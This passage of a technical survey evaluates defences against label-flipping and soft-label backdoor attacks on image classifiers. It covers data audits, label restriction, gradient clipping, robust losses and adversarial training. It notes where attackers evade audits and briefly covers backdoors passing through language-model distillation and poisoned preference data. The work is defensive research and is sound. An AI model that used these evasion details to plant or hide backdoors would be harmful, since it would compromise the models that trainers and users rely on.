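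Training changes the features until they fit the labels. To classify a mislabelled dog as a cat, the network has to move its features towards those of cats. The dog's nearest neighbours are then cats or other mislabelled dogs, all labelled "cat", so its disagreement score is low. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) makes the same objection to auditing with a model trained on noisy labels, because a model that has memorised a wrong label treats it as correct. The paper adds that a rare but correct example can be harder to memorise than a common error, so the audit may delete the correct example instead of the error.

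This explains a disagreement about neighbour audits. Deep k-NN flags an image if its label differs from the most common label among its neighbours. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) write in *SAGE* that this method has no advantage when an attacker manipulates labels. Their claim fits the results on the poisoned model's features, but nearly the same test detects flipped labels well on DINOv2's features.

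The alternative that needs the least compute is a loss filter, which deletes the examples on which the trained model has the highest loss. It needs no extra encoder, but Dey and Islam found that to catch 90% of the flips, it had to delete 14,382 honestly labelled images in the truck-to-deer attack and 29,393 in the dog-to-cat attack. The trimmed-prototype audit on DINOv2 features deleted 69 and 2,082, respectively. On dog-to-cat, loss still detected flips better than neighbour disagreement on the same model's features, with an AUPRC of 0.10 against 0.05. The model's outputs seem to retain slightly more information than its features about which labels were hard to fit.

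DINOv2 does not improve every filter. Among images labelled "cat" in the dog-to-cat attack, activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned model's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's. This filter looks for a group of images that stands apart, without comparing any image with its label. In DINOv2's features, dogs and cats overlap, and k-means split the images labelled "cat" almost in half. Dey and Islam think the poisoned model separates the flipped dogs because it has learned the trigger. Since those dogs don't carry the trigger, the model may instead have moved their features close to those of the cats while still keeping them in a separate group.

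### What the audits cost

A detection score matters only if retraining on the audited data produces a better model. Dey and Islam retrained ResNet-32 three times on the data left after each audit. Their version of SPECTRE closely matched the published truck-to-deer result.

| Attack and audit | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no audit | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
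| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, trimmed prototypes | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, no audit | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, trimmed prototypes | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

SPECTRE deleted 20% of the training set, and the prototype audit deleted about 6%. In the truck-to-deer attack, both defenses almost entirely removed the backdoor, and the prototype audit brought clean accuracy to within half a percentage point of the 92.6% that a model reaches on clean labels. In the dog-to-cat attack, the model still misclassified about half of the dog images containing the trigger after SPECTRE and about a quarter after the prototype audit.

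SPECTRE deletes so many unflipped images largely because it scores each class separately, and a trainer who doesn't know which class contains the flips has to delete the same share of every class. To catch 90% of the truck-to-deer flips this way, SPECTRE deleted 8,555 unflipped images, activation clustering 8,630 and spectral signatures 11,145. For dog-to-cat, SPECTRE and spectral signatures never reached 90%, even after deleting half of every class. When Dey and Islam limited SPECTRE to the class containing the flips, it caught 82.8% of the dog-to-cat flips and deleted 1,739 unflipped images. The prototype audit is at most slightly better than SPECTRE when the class is known.

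The prototype audit has no tested rule for deciding how many images to delete. Its budgets of 2,981 and 2,728 are the numbers of images whose neighbour-disagreement score exceeded 0.5. The two scores have different scales, so applying the same threshold to the untrimmed prototype score would have deleted 61 images in one attack and three in the other.

Otsu's method could set the threshold automatically by splitting the scores into two groups that differ as much as possible. With untrimmed prototypes, it flagged 1,405 images in the truck-to-deer attack, including 88.3% of the flips, and 1,630 images in the dog-to-cat attack, including 70.8%. Deleting the flagged images would have removed only about 80 honest ones in the truck-to-deer attack. Dey and Islam did not retrain a model without the flagged images, so the effect on the backdoor is unknown.

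A small set of verified labels could also help set the threshold. With 1,000 verified images and a target of 5% false alarms, neighbour disagreement caught 81.9% of the dog-to-cat flips, compared with 67.7% at the fixed threshold of 0.5, but it also flagged about 1,000 more images. The verified images changed only the threshold, so the audit's ranking stayed the same.

The frozen encoder takes less computing time than SPECTRE. Running DINOv2 over all 50,000 images took 278 seconds, about 8% of one training run, and the features can be reused in later audits. The entire process, including the final training, took the equivalent of 1.08 training runs, compared with 2.00 for SPECTRE, because SPECTRE requires a trained model first.

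### Confident Learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) presents a widely applicable method for finding accidental labelling errors. It uses cross-validation, so the model that predicts an example's class has not trained on that example. For every class j, the method computes a threshold t_j, the average probability the model gives to j over all examples labelled j. An example labelled i probably belongs to j if its predicted probability for j is at least t_j. If several classes reach their thresholds, the method picks the most probable.

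Suppose the threshold is 0.7 for cats and 0.9 for dogs. If the model gives an image labelled "cat" a 93% probability of being a dog, the method counts it as a dog mislabelled as a cat. It wouldn't do so at 85%, because the model is usually more confident than that about dogs. Separate thresholds keep the method from flagging too many images as mislabelled members of a class about which the model is overconfident.

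Northcutt and colleagues' method, Confident Learning, assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class. FLIP violates this assumption by choosing particular images whose labels it changes. Dey and Islam still tested Confident Learning under favourable conditions, using cross-validated predictions from DINOv2 features. They let every method delete the same number of images.

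| Score | Dog-to-cat AUROC | Dog-to-cat AUPRC | Dog-to-cat success | Truck-to-deer AUPRC | Truck-to-deer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% | 0.614 | 8.6% |
| Prototypes | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% | 0.968 | 0.4% |
| Trimmed prototypes | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% | 0.976 | 0.2% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% | 0.584 | 51.3% |

In the dog-to-cat attack, Confident Learning had a higher AUROC than either prototype audit but left more than twice as much attack success after deletion. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, whereas deletion affects only the top few percent. AUPRC is a better predictor of the remaining attack success, but still a poor one. In the truck-to-deer attack, Confident Learning and neighbour disagreement had similar AUPRCs, yet one left six times as much attack success as the other.

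Dey and Islam also point out that trimming the prototypes improved detection of dog-to-cat flips but led to a slightly worse model. That difference is 2.7 points, and the trimmed audit's result varied by about 2.5 points between training runs, so it could easily be chance. The results for Confident Learning are much too far apart to be explained by chance.

### Judging an audit

A fair test therefore has to end with a retrained model. Part of that model's attack success is ordinary error, measured at 6.1% on clean labels. Subtracting this leaves the dog-to-cat attack with an effect of 88.6 percentage points without an audit, 45.2 after SPECTRE and 18.2 after the prototype audit. The prototype audit leaves about a fifth of the attack's effect, a little less than the raw success rates suggest.

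A fair comparison of audits also needs equal deletion budgets, since an audit that deletes more data has more chances to catch flipped labels. In the dog-to-cat comparison, SPECTRE had the larger budget but reduced attack success less than the prototype audit did, so the unequal budgets don't explain that result. They may explain some of the prototype audit's lead in clean accuracy.

An audit's results also depend on which classes it removes images from. Dey and Islam first used SPECTRE to delete the 2,728 highest-scoring images overall, and 2,372 of them fell outside the class that held nearly all the flips. This caught 23.3% of the flips, compared with 80.5% when they deleted the same number of images from that class alone. SPECTRE's scores are not comparable between classes, so the first test would have made it look much weaker than it is.

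Deleting almost all the training data would defeat any attack, so attack success means little unless it is reported with the data and accuracy lost. Han and colleagues report all three for SAGE, an audit that compares images with a few examples verified as clean or poisoned. In their backdoor tests, the only method with significantly lower attack success than SAGE discarded so much data that accuracy fell below 50%. They tested only attacks that alter images and leave correct labels in place, so their results are weak evidence about label attacks.

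The last requirement is to test the audit against an attacker who knows how it works. In Dey and Islam's experiments, this test reversed the ranking of the scores, and the one that had looked best became the easiest to evade.

### Flips that would pass unnoticed

The prototype audit removed the truck-to-deer backdoor but only weakened the dog-to-cat one. Dey and Islam tried to predict this difference from the images alone. For a pair such as dog and cat, they computed the neighbour-disagreement score each dog would have if it alone were relabelled as a cat. They then counted the dogs that would pass the audit by scoring 0.5 or less, meaning that at least half of their neighbours were already labelled "cat". After the prototype audit, attack success for the four pairs they tested was as follows:

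| Attack | Flips that would pass | AUPRC | Success before audit | Success after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.976 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 0.789 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.786 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.727 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

Detection gets worse as the count rises, but the final attack success does not rise steadily with it. It is near zero for the pair with a count of zero and about 24% for the other three, although their counts differ by a factor of 3.7. At most, the count distinguishes pairs where an attacker has some unnoticed flips from pairs with none. The evidence for even this is thin, because 29 of CIFAR-10's 90 ordered pairs have a count of zero and Dey and Islam retrained models for only one of them.

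A trainer can't use the count to screen a suspect dataset, because computing it requires clean labels. The count also underestimates how many labels an attacker can flip undetected, because flipped labels near each other make each other look correct. Suppose a dog's 20 neighbours are all really dogs, and an attacker relabels the dog and 12 of the neighbours as cats. Only the other eight neighbours have a different label from the dog, so it scores 0.4 and passes the audit. A correctly labelled dog with the same neighbours scores 0.6, so the audit deletes it.

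Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*, observed this effect on CIFAR-10 with an audit based on the method of Zhu and colleagues. When all the errors in a class received the same wrong label, detection worsened at high error rates, which they attribute to identical errors in the same neighbourhood. A FLIP attack that changes only 3% of all labels can still concentrate errors in this way. The dog-to-cat attack changed the labels of 28% of the dog images.

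### Why more deletion stops helping

Deleting more flipped labels doesn't always weaken the backdoor further. In one of Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat experiments, the attacker chose flips to evade the prototype audit, and both audits then deleted 5% of the data. Neighbour disagreement caught 45.0% of the flips and the prototype audit caught 28.4%. After retraining, attack success was 22.2% and 24.2% respectively, a difference too small to distinguish from chance over three runs. Each audit lowered attack success by only four or five points.

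The experiment doesn't show why. One possible reason is that an audit deletes the flipped examples that fit worst with the examples around them, and those that remain may account for more of the attack's effect. The audit also deletes correctly labeled images of dogs that look like cats, which would have helped the network tell the classes apart.

The evidence for a general ceiling is limited. When Dey and Islam raised the number of neighbours from 200 to 500 in the truck-to-deer attack, the audit deleted more images and attack success fell from 0.7% to 0.3%, even though AUPRC had already peaked. They conclude that trainers should try other responses to suspicious labels, such as correcting them or giving them less weight.

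### How far the results carry

Dey and Islam's audit results cover one dataset, one architecture, one trigger and one number of flips. They chose three of the four pairs with the highest counts of unnoticed flips, so other pairs in CIFAR-10 may be easier to defend, though other kinds of images may be much harder.

Classifying each CIFAR-10 image by its nearest neighbours in DINOv2's feature space gives the correct class for 96.3% of images. DINOv2 had never seen the CIFAR-10 labels, but it had already learned from similar images. If an encoder can't distinguish two classes, its features can't be used to detect labels swapped between them. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports that embeddings lose detail that some medical labels depend on. If a small lesion barely changes the features of a chest X-ray, comparing the X-ray with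 its neighbours can't show whether a "no lesion" label is false.

Real datasets also contain many accidental labeling errors. Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. If an attacker flipped another 3% of the labels in such a dataset, accidental errors would outnumber the flips by more than three to one, and an audit that deleted 6% of the data might remove mostly accidental errors.

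When few CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, however, the method overestimated the number of errors, so it flagged many correct labels. Sieberichs and colleagues found this with all five encoders they tried.

### Extending the scores to soft labels

Dey and Islam did not test soft labels. Their scores have natural extensions, but the ones described here are untested.

For neighbour disagreement, let y_i be the soft label of image i and ȳ_i the average soft label of its k neighbours. The score could be half the L1 distance between them:

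d_soft(i) = ½ ‖y_i − ȳ_i‖₁

With hard labels, this equals the original score. If y_i is the one-hot label for class c, the distance is 2(1 − ȳ_{i,c}), and half of that is the share of neighbours with a different label.

The threshold of 0.5 would no longer work. Suppose a truck's neighbours all have the label (1, 0, 0), and softFLIP has changed the truck's own label to (0.72, 0.24, 0.04), which gives a score of 0.28. An honest label of (0.6, 0.4, 0) for a blurred picture would score 0.3 if its neighbours averaged (0.9, 0.1, 0), so the honest label would look more suspicious than the poisoned one. If the attacker mixes softFLIP's label with the true label, giving the true label a weight of 0.8, the score stays at 0.2 or below whenever the neighbours have honest hard labels, and the attack still works well.

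A supplier who controls every label can reduce the score to 0. If all the trucks in a neighbourhood carry the label (0.72, 0.24, 0.04), each label equals its neighbours' average. The trainer would need some labels from an independent source to notice the shift.

Zhu and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between an image's hard label and the average label of its neighbours, and treat a lower value as more suspicious. If the average is (0.6, 0.4, 0), a hard label for the first class scores 0.83 and one for the second scores 0.55. The same formula can be applied to soft labels, and a soft label of (0.6, 0.4, 0) would score 1. The altered truck label would score 0.95 among honest neighbours, so this version has the same difficulty detecting small changes.

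For the prototype score, each image could contribute to every class's prototype in proportion to its label's probability for that class. The score would then subtract the average similarity under the soft label:

p_soft(i) = max_c ⟨f_i, μ_c⟩ − Σ_c y_{i,c} ⟨f_i, μ_c⟩

With the earlier similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the altered truck label scores 0.8 − 0.712 = 0.088, compared with 0.3 for a full flip to deer. The score also penalises unaltered labels that express real uncertainty, unless the image is equally similar to every class the label includes.

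A loss filter or Confident Learning could use the KL divergence between the soft label and a cross-validated prediction. Unlike cross-entropy, KL divergence is zero whenever the prediction matches the label exactly, so these checks would not treat every ambiguous image as an error.

SPECTRE and the other filters that search within classes must assign each image to a class. Choosing the most probable class would fail against softFLIP whenever the true label's weight is above one half, because no class would then contain a misplaced group for the filter to find.

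Deleting suspicious images makes less sense when an attacker has altered every label slightly. Removing the most suspicious 6% would leave the other 94% with altered labels, so an audit of soft labels would probably have to correct the labels instead.

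## Limiting what each label can do in training

Auditing detects labels that look out of place, so it helps little if an attacker has shifted every label slightly. A trainer can also limit each label's effect on training without knowing which labels are false. These limits range from a few lines of code to a different training algorithm.

### Checking that labels are valid

Rejecting every label with a negative entry or a sum other than one limits the shift in the logit gradient to √2. Rejecting bad labels is much better than rescaling them. Dividing (1, 0, 0.4) by its sum gives the valid label (0.71, 0, 0.29), but hides that the supplier sent something no softmax would produce. Rescaling leaves (−9, 10, 0) unchanged because it already sums to one.

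The check still allows any valid label, including all of softFLIP's. softFLIP is a good test case for the other restrictions because Jha and colleagues published its results for several values of α, the weight of the true label in the mix.

### Keeping only the top class

Above α = 0.5, the true class is always the top class in softFLIP's labels, since its probability is at least α. At lower values, a wrong class c can come out on top only if

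s_c − s_y > α / (1 − α)

where s_c and s_y are the optimised label's probabilities for class c and the true class before mixing. At α = 0.4, the wrong class has to lead by two-thirds.

The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 for values of α above 0.5, with the largest possible L1 distance from the true label, 2(1 − α). The last row gives results for models trained on clean labels.

| Weight α | Largest L1 distance | ResNet-32, sinusoidal | ResNet-32, four-corner patch | ResNet-32, three pixels | ResNet-18, sinusoidal |
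|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 99.9% | 100% | 31.1% | 95.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 99.0% | 100% | 5.1% | 86.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 25.3% | 100% | 0.1% | 33.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

A reviewer who compared each label's top class with the truth would find no errors in any row. Yet at α = 0.9, where every label gives the true class at least 90% probability, the patch trigger works every time. The only outward sign is the trained model's lower clean accuracy, which is 90.85% in that case, compared with 92.52% for a model trained on clean labels.

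If the trainer replaced every label with its top class before training, this would restore exactly the true labels in every row, so training would produce an ordinary clean model and the attack would fail. This is a deduction from how Jha and colleagues constructed the labels, and they did not run the experiment. They did test rounded labels, but they rounded the optimised label before mixing in the true one, so the student still trained on soft labels. The patch trigger still succeeded every time at α = 0.9.

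If a trainer keeps only each label's top class, an attacker has to change some of those classes to have an effect. The attack then consists of ordinary label flips, which audits can look for. But FLIP shows that such flips can be very effective, and the audits that Dey and Islam tested removed only some of the resulting backdoors.

Flips are also easier to hide when the trainer has no true labels to compare against. A teacher that is 94% accurate on 50,000 new images mislabels 3,000, twice as many as the 1,500 flips in the strongest version of FLIP. An attacker who sends a file of labels could make the flips look like a competent teacher's mistakes.

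### What hard labels cost the student

Keeping only the top class discards what the student could learn from the other probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the resulting drop in accuracy seems to be small. A student that Jha and colleagues distilled from a teacher's soft labels reached 94.39%, and a ResNet-18 trained on the true hard labels reached 94.09%. These figures come from different experiments, so the 0.3-point difference is only a rough estimate of the drop. It also doesn't account for errors in a teacher's top classes.

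Replacing soft labels with hard ones can do much more harm in other cases. The small network of Hinton and colleagues made almost twice as many errors on handwritten digits when trained without soft labels. Another of their student networks never saw a 3 in training, and the teacher's top classes alone would have taught it almost nothing about 3s. If the soft labels record annotators' votes, hard labels also remove the information about how much the annotators disagree.

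Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a thief could use the same countermeasure against their own defence, GRAD². The thief trained only on the top class of each altered label, using CIFAR-100 images to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-10 images to copy a CIFAR-100 classifier.

Using only the top classes gave the thief mixed results. In most settings, the thief did worse than with full probabilities, including when the owner altered the labels little or not at all. But larger alterations did less additional harm, and the thief could keep more of the original accuracy when the owner altered the labels aggressively.

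The initial loss is unsurprising because a CIFAR-100 photograph of an apple, for example, has no correct label among CIFAR-10's classes. Its top class therefore gives little information, while the full set of probabilities shows how the owner's model responds to it. A trainer whose images belong to the model's classes would probably lose less.

The thief resists larger alterations because a label's top class can't change if its lead is larger than the L1 distance the label moves. Moving a label by a distance of e takes at most e/2 from the top class and adds at most e/2 to a rival. Keeping the top class therefore protects confident labels much better than ambiguous ones. An honest label of (0.95, 0.05, 0) keeps its top class under any movement smaller than 0.9, but (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) can lose it after a movement of just over 0.3.

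The experiment measured general accuracy, so it gives no direct evidence about backdoors. Hard labels can also pass on some unwanted behaviour, as in the subliminal learning experiment where training on a teacher's chosen tokens made a student better at counting letters.

### Keeping the top few classes

Trainers can keep only the two or three largest probabilities in each label, which might preserve most of the benefit of soft labels. Some suppliers already shorten labels this way to hinder model theft. In 2022, Mazeika and colleagues reported that OpenAI's API returned about 2% of the available probabilities and AI21 Studio's about 0.03%. They objected that shortening labels deprives honest users of useful information about uncertainty.

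Truncation limits how many classes an attacker can use for each image but does not usefully limit how far the label can move. For example, an image whose true class is the first might have the label (0.72, 0.24, 0.04). Keeping the top two classes and rescaling gives (0.75, 0.25, 0), which only reduces the distance to the true label from 0.56 to 0.5.

An attacker can also plan for truncation. The greedy algorithm of Mazeika and colleagues adds probability to only one class. If the honest label is (1, 0, 0) and the limit is 0.2, the algorithm produces a label such as (0.9, 0, 0.1). Truncation that keeps two classes leaves this label unchanged.

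If the trainer doesn't rescale after truncating, the labels no longer sum to one. For a label y with sum S and a prediction p, the gradient at the logits is then

Sp − y = S(p − y/S)

This is the gradient for the rescaled label, multiplied by S. Without rescaling, an image whose two largest probabilities sum to 0.6 therefore has 60% of the usual weight in training, and a supplier can reduce an image's influence by making its label flatter.

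There is some evidence that backdoors survive truncation in language models. Dubiński and colleagues' student model acquired its French backdoor from only the 32 most likely tokens at each position. This truncation removed most of a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, but the teacher could still influence the student through 32 probabilities at every position.

### Capping the distance from a trusted label

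If the trainer has a trusted reference label r for each image, they can limit how far the supplied label y may be from it. When the L1 distance is greater than a cap e, the trainer moves the label back towards the reference:

y′ = r + (e / ‖y − r‖₁)(y − r)

The result is a weighted average of two valid labels, so it is also valid. For example, if the reference is (1, 0, 0), the supplied label is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and the cap is 0.4, the result is about (0.80, 0.17, 0.03). Under this cap, a supplied label can shift the logit gradient by at most 0.28 from the one the reference would give. With a cap of 0.2, the limit is 0.14.

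softFLIP's results suggest that such caps are weak if every label may move. At a maximum distance of 0.4, the sinusoidal trigger worked 99.0% of the time on ResNet-32 and 86.1% on ResNet-18. Halving the distance reduced these rates to 25.3% and 33.6%, which is a real improvement, but made no difference to the patch trigger on ResNet-32.

A cap may protect even less than the table implies, because softFLIP's mixing shrinks every change in proportion, while a cap limits only the large ones. Mixing at α = 0.9 turns an optimised label of (0.9, 0.1, 0) into (0.99, 0.01, 0), but a cap of 0.2 leaves it unchanged. An attacker facing a cap can make the largest permitted change on every image where it helps. The attacker can also account for the cap when optimising the labels, whereas Jha and colleagues optimised their labels first and shrank them afterwards.

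A cap on each label is weak partly because it can still allow a large total movement across the dataset. FLIP's 1,500 hard flips move labels by a combined L1 distance of 3,000, while a cap of 0.2 per label allows up to 10,000 across 50,000 images. Keeping the total to 3,000 would require a cap of 0.06. The patch version of FLIP worked 95.3% of the time with 300 flips, a total distance of 600, which corresponds to a cap of 0.012.

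The total movement of the labels is also an unreliable measure of danger. With the sinusoidal trigger, 1,500 full flips succeeded far more often than softFLIP did at α = 0.9, although softFLIP could have moved the labels more in total. Concentrating the movement in a few well-chosen images seems to have worked better for that trigger. A trainer would therefore want to limit both how far each label moves and how many labels move, but even an honest supplier of soft labels has reason to move nearly all of them.

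A tight cap also removes much of the information that makes soft labels useful. Suppose the reference is a majority vote for cat, or (1, 0, 0), and the honest votes are split (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The distance between them is 0.8, and capping it at 0.2 would change the soft label to (0.9, 0.075, 0.025). The problem is worse for distillation at a high temperature, which deliberately flattens the labels. The earlier example at a temperature of 4, (0.419, 0.326, 0.254), is about 1.16 from the hard label.

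The trainer also needs a source for the reference. A trainer with a trusted hard label for every image could train on those alone, so capping the supplier's soft labels makes sense only if the information they still carry is worth the risk. If the reference comes from another model, the cap must be loose enough to allow for ordinary differences between that model's labels and the supplier's, and an attacker can alter labels within the same limit.

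### Mixing in trusted labels

Mixing is simpler than capping, since the trainer just averages each supplied label with a trusted one. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so for a true label y, a supplied label s and a prediction p,

H(αy + (1 − α)s, p) = αH(y, p) + (1 − α)H(s, p)

Training on the mixture is the same as adding two losses, one for the trusted labels and one for the supplied labels. Many distillation methods already do this. The trusted labels reduce the attacker's influence on each training step but don't remove it.

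softFLIP's table is direct evidence about this defence. A trainer who gives the true labels 80% of the weight and softFLIP's labels 20% gets exactly the training labels in the row for α = 0.8, where two of the three triggers still work. BackWeak also survived mixing, since its students already gave the correct labels half the weight.

Giving the trusted labels more weight would help, but it shrinks the honest part of the teacher's contribution by the same factor as the malicious part. At α = 0.9, a teacher's probability of 0.3 for a plausible second class becomes 0.03. Whether distillation is still worth doing at that weight depends on the task, and it can't be judged from softFLIP's results because none of its labels were honest.

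### Combining several annotators

A trainer without trusted labels can average the labels of m suppliers, so that one dishonest supplier can move the average by at most 2/m. This multiplies the cost of labelling by m and requires the suppliers to be independent. Ten accounts run by one person, or ten models trained from the same compromised teacher, provide little protection.

One hostile supplier in ten can be enough for the attack to succeed. If the other nine give every image its true label with certainty, the averaged labels match softFLIP at α = 0.9, and the patch trigger succeeds every time.

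Crowd workers usually vote for one class instead of sending probabilities. Jha and colleagues' test with optimised labels rounded before mixing matches this case, since a rounded label is a vote. The table presents their results as if one dishonest annotator voted alongside several honest ones who always agree, and the trainer used the share of votes as a soft label.

| Annotators per image | ResNet-32, sinusoidal | ResNet-32, four-corner patch | ResNet-18, sinusoidal |
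|---|---|---|---|
| 5, one dishonest | 99.0% | 99.3% | 57.3% |
| 10, one dishonest | 29.2% | 100% | 3.9% |

Restricting the attacker to votes made a clear difference on ResNet-18 and almost none on ResNet-32. If the trainer took the majority vote instead, the dishonest annotator would change nothing unless the honest annotators disagreed.

### Clipping gradients

The remaining restrictions act on the training algorithm and don't need trusted labels. Many trainers already use gradient clipping to prevent unstable updates. If a gradient g is longer than a threshold τ, clipping replaces it with τg/‖g‖, which has the same direction but length τ.

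Clipping usually applies to the average gradient of a whole batch. It then shrinks the contributions of genuine and false labels by the same factor and leaves the direction of the update unchanged, so it does little to weaken an attack that works by slightly changing that direction.

Clipping each example's gradient separately limits how much one example can contribute, but it has no effect on a false label whose gradient is already shorter than the threshold. When the prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), changing the true label (1, 0, 0) to a false label (0.8, 0.2, 0) reduces the length of the logit gradient from 0.37 to 0.14. Clipping at a threshold of 0.2 would shorten the true label's gradient and leave the false label's gradient unchanged.

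*Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier finding by Menon and colleagues that clipping parameter gradients does little against wrong labels. For a linear model, it is equivalent to clipping at the logits. An example that the model fits very badly therefore still contributes a gradient of size up to the clipping threshold τ, however implausible its label is.

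Menon and colleagues clipped the gradient at the predicted probabilities instead. With a hard label, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the labelled class. Its derivative with respect to p_y has size 1/p_y, which grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. Capping this at τ changes the loss to

1 − τp_y + log τ, when p_y is at most 1/τ

and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The derivative with respect to the labelled class's logit then has size τp_y(1 − p_y), compared with 1 − p_y for ordinary cross-entropy. If τ is 10 and p_y is 0.001, the pull falls from 0.999 to 0.010. The model largely ignores a label that it considers almost impossible.

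*LogitClip* limits the length of the logit vector before the loss is computed. This keeps every class's probability above a fixed positive minimum, so the loss from one wrong label has an upper limit. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022), which introduced LogitClip, reports that it made training more robust to noisy labels and that combining it with gradient clipping helped further.

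Ordinary clipping can help when some labels are randomly wrong. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) studies training that estimates gradients from changes in the loss, without backpropagation. Clipping raised test accuracy when up to 40% of the labels were wrong. It affected mislabelled examples much more often than others because their estimated gradients were larger. Once half the labels were wrong, the two groups behaved similarly and the benefit disappeared. An attacker who keeps gradients small would remove this difference with far fewer false labels.

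### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Clipping at the probabilities is one of several ways to make the loss less sensitive to wrong labels. The simplest robust loss is mean absolute error, which here is the L1 distance between the prediction and the label, up to a constant factor. For a hard label it equals 2(1 − p_y), so the loss on one wrong label is at most 2.

The earlier example had ten images that a model cannot tell apart, nine labelled as the first class and one as the third. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts the average of these labels. Mean absolute error gives a total loss of 20 − 18p₁ − 2p₃, which is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the first class. It acts as a majority vote among images the model cannot tell apart, so the false label does not affect the result.

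There is also a general argument for random errors. With K classes, the losses for all possible labels of an image add up to 2(K − 1), whatever the model predicts. Suppose a share η of the labels is wrong and each wrong class is equally likely. If ℓ is the loss on the true label, the expected loss is

(1 − ηK/(K − 1))ℓ + 2η

If the factor in front of ℓ is positive, the model with the lowest expected loss on the noisy labels also has the lowest expected loss on the true labels. With ten classes, the factor is positive for any error rate below 90%.

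An attacker may concentrate the errors among similar images. If six of the ten similar images carry the same false label, a model trained with mean absolute error puts all its probability on the false class, while one trained with cross-entropy keeps 40% on the true class. FLIP's dog-to-cat attack relabels 28% of all dogs, almost always as cats, so false labels could form a majority in some groups of similar images.

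Models also learn slowly with mean absolute error, because the small gradient that protects them from implausible false labels also stops them from learning difficult true ones. Ye and colleagues survey several compromises between this loss and cross-entropy. Generalised cross-entropy, for instance, uses (1 − p_y^q)/q, which approaches cross-entropy as q falls to 0 and equals half the mean absolute error at q = 1. Symmetric cross-entropy adds the two losses.

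Optimized gradient clipping adjusts the clipping threshold τ throughout training. At each step, it fits two bell curves to the losses in the batch and treats the group with lower losses as clean. It then sets τ so that the other group's average clipped gradient is at most a fixed multiple of the clean group's.

On CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong at random, this raised accuracy only slightly over a fixed threshold, from 84.6% to 85.2%. The gain was much larger when the errors had a pattern. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 81.5% when the chance of an error depended on the true class, and from 44.2% to 78.3% when it depended on the image. A fixed threshold that works for random errors can evidently fail on structured ones, and an attacker's label flips are more structured than any of these errors.

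The adaptive method relies on false labels having higher losses than true ones. That was only weakly true in the dog-to-cat attack, where Dey and Islam's loss filter had to delete more than half of the unflipped images to catch 90% of the flipped ones. They did not test robust losses but suggest trying one that could tolerate the flips an audit misses. The closest evidence comes from preference data, where noise-robust DPO was the best method against random flips but by far the worst against targeted ones.

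Most robust losses assume a single labelled class, so they must be extended to handle soft labels. One extension averages the loss over the classes, weighted by their probabilities in the label. For mean absolute error, this gives 2 − 2Σ_c y_c p_c, which is lowest when the prediction gives the label's top class a probability of 1. A model that could fit every label perfectly would therefore learn the same predictions as if each label were replaced by its top class, and softFLIP with α above 0.5 would fail. Real training stops before that point, and the smaller probabilities in the labels still affect the gradients, so this extension needs to be tested experimentally.

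### Training against label flips

Adversarial training usually means training a model on inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) applies the idea to labels. Its method, FLORAL, trains a support vector machine while a simulated attacker repeatedly flips the most influential labels.

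A support vector machine gives each training example i a weight λ_i between 0 and a fixed maximum C. Examples with a weight of zero have no effect on the boundary between the two classes, and those with large weights largely determine it. Each round of FLORAL has three steps:

1. The simulated attacker finds the B examples with the largest weights.
2. It flips the labels of k of them, chosen at random. In the main experiments, k is half of B.
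3. The model takes one gradient step on its weights using the flipped labels, then adjusts them to satisfy the machine's constraints.

With labels ỹ of +1 or −1 and a kernel K_ij that measures the similarity of examples i and j, the model minimises

½ Σ_i Σ_j λ_i λ_j ỹ_i ỹ_j K_ij − Σ_i λ_i

subject to Σ_i ỹ_i λ_i = 0 and 0 ≤ λ_i ≤ C

An attacker does more damage by flipping the labels of examples that define the decision boundary than by choosing the flips that raise the training loss most. Bal and colleagues reject the second design, though it is more obvious, because its flips fall on examples far from the boundary, where they are easy to spot and a support vector machine is already fairly robust to them.

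If the data already contains false labels, the simulated attacker sometimes flips them back. On Moon, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, it flipped back 25% to 35% of them. Bal and colleagues also prove that FLORAL converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and takes small enough steps, but the proof doesn't guarantee anything about the finished model's predictions.

The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test data at the end of training. IMDB is a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and the MNIST task is to tell 1s from 7s. For IMDB, the neural network was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. For the other datasets, it was a small network.

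| Dataset | Labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
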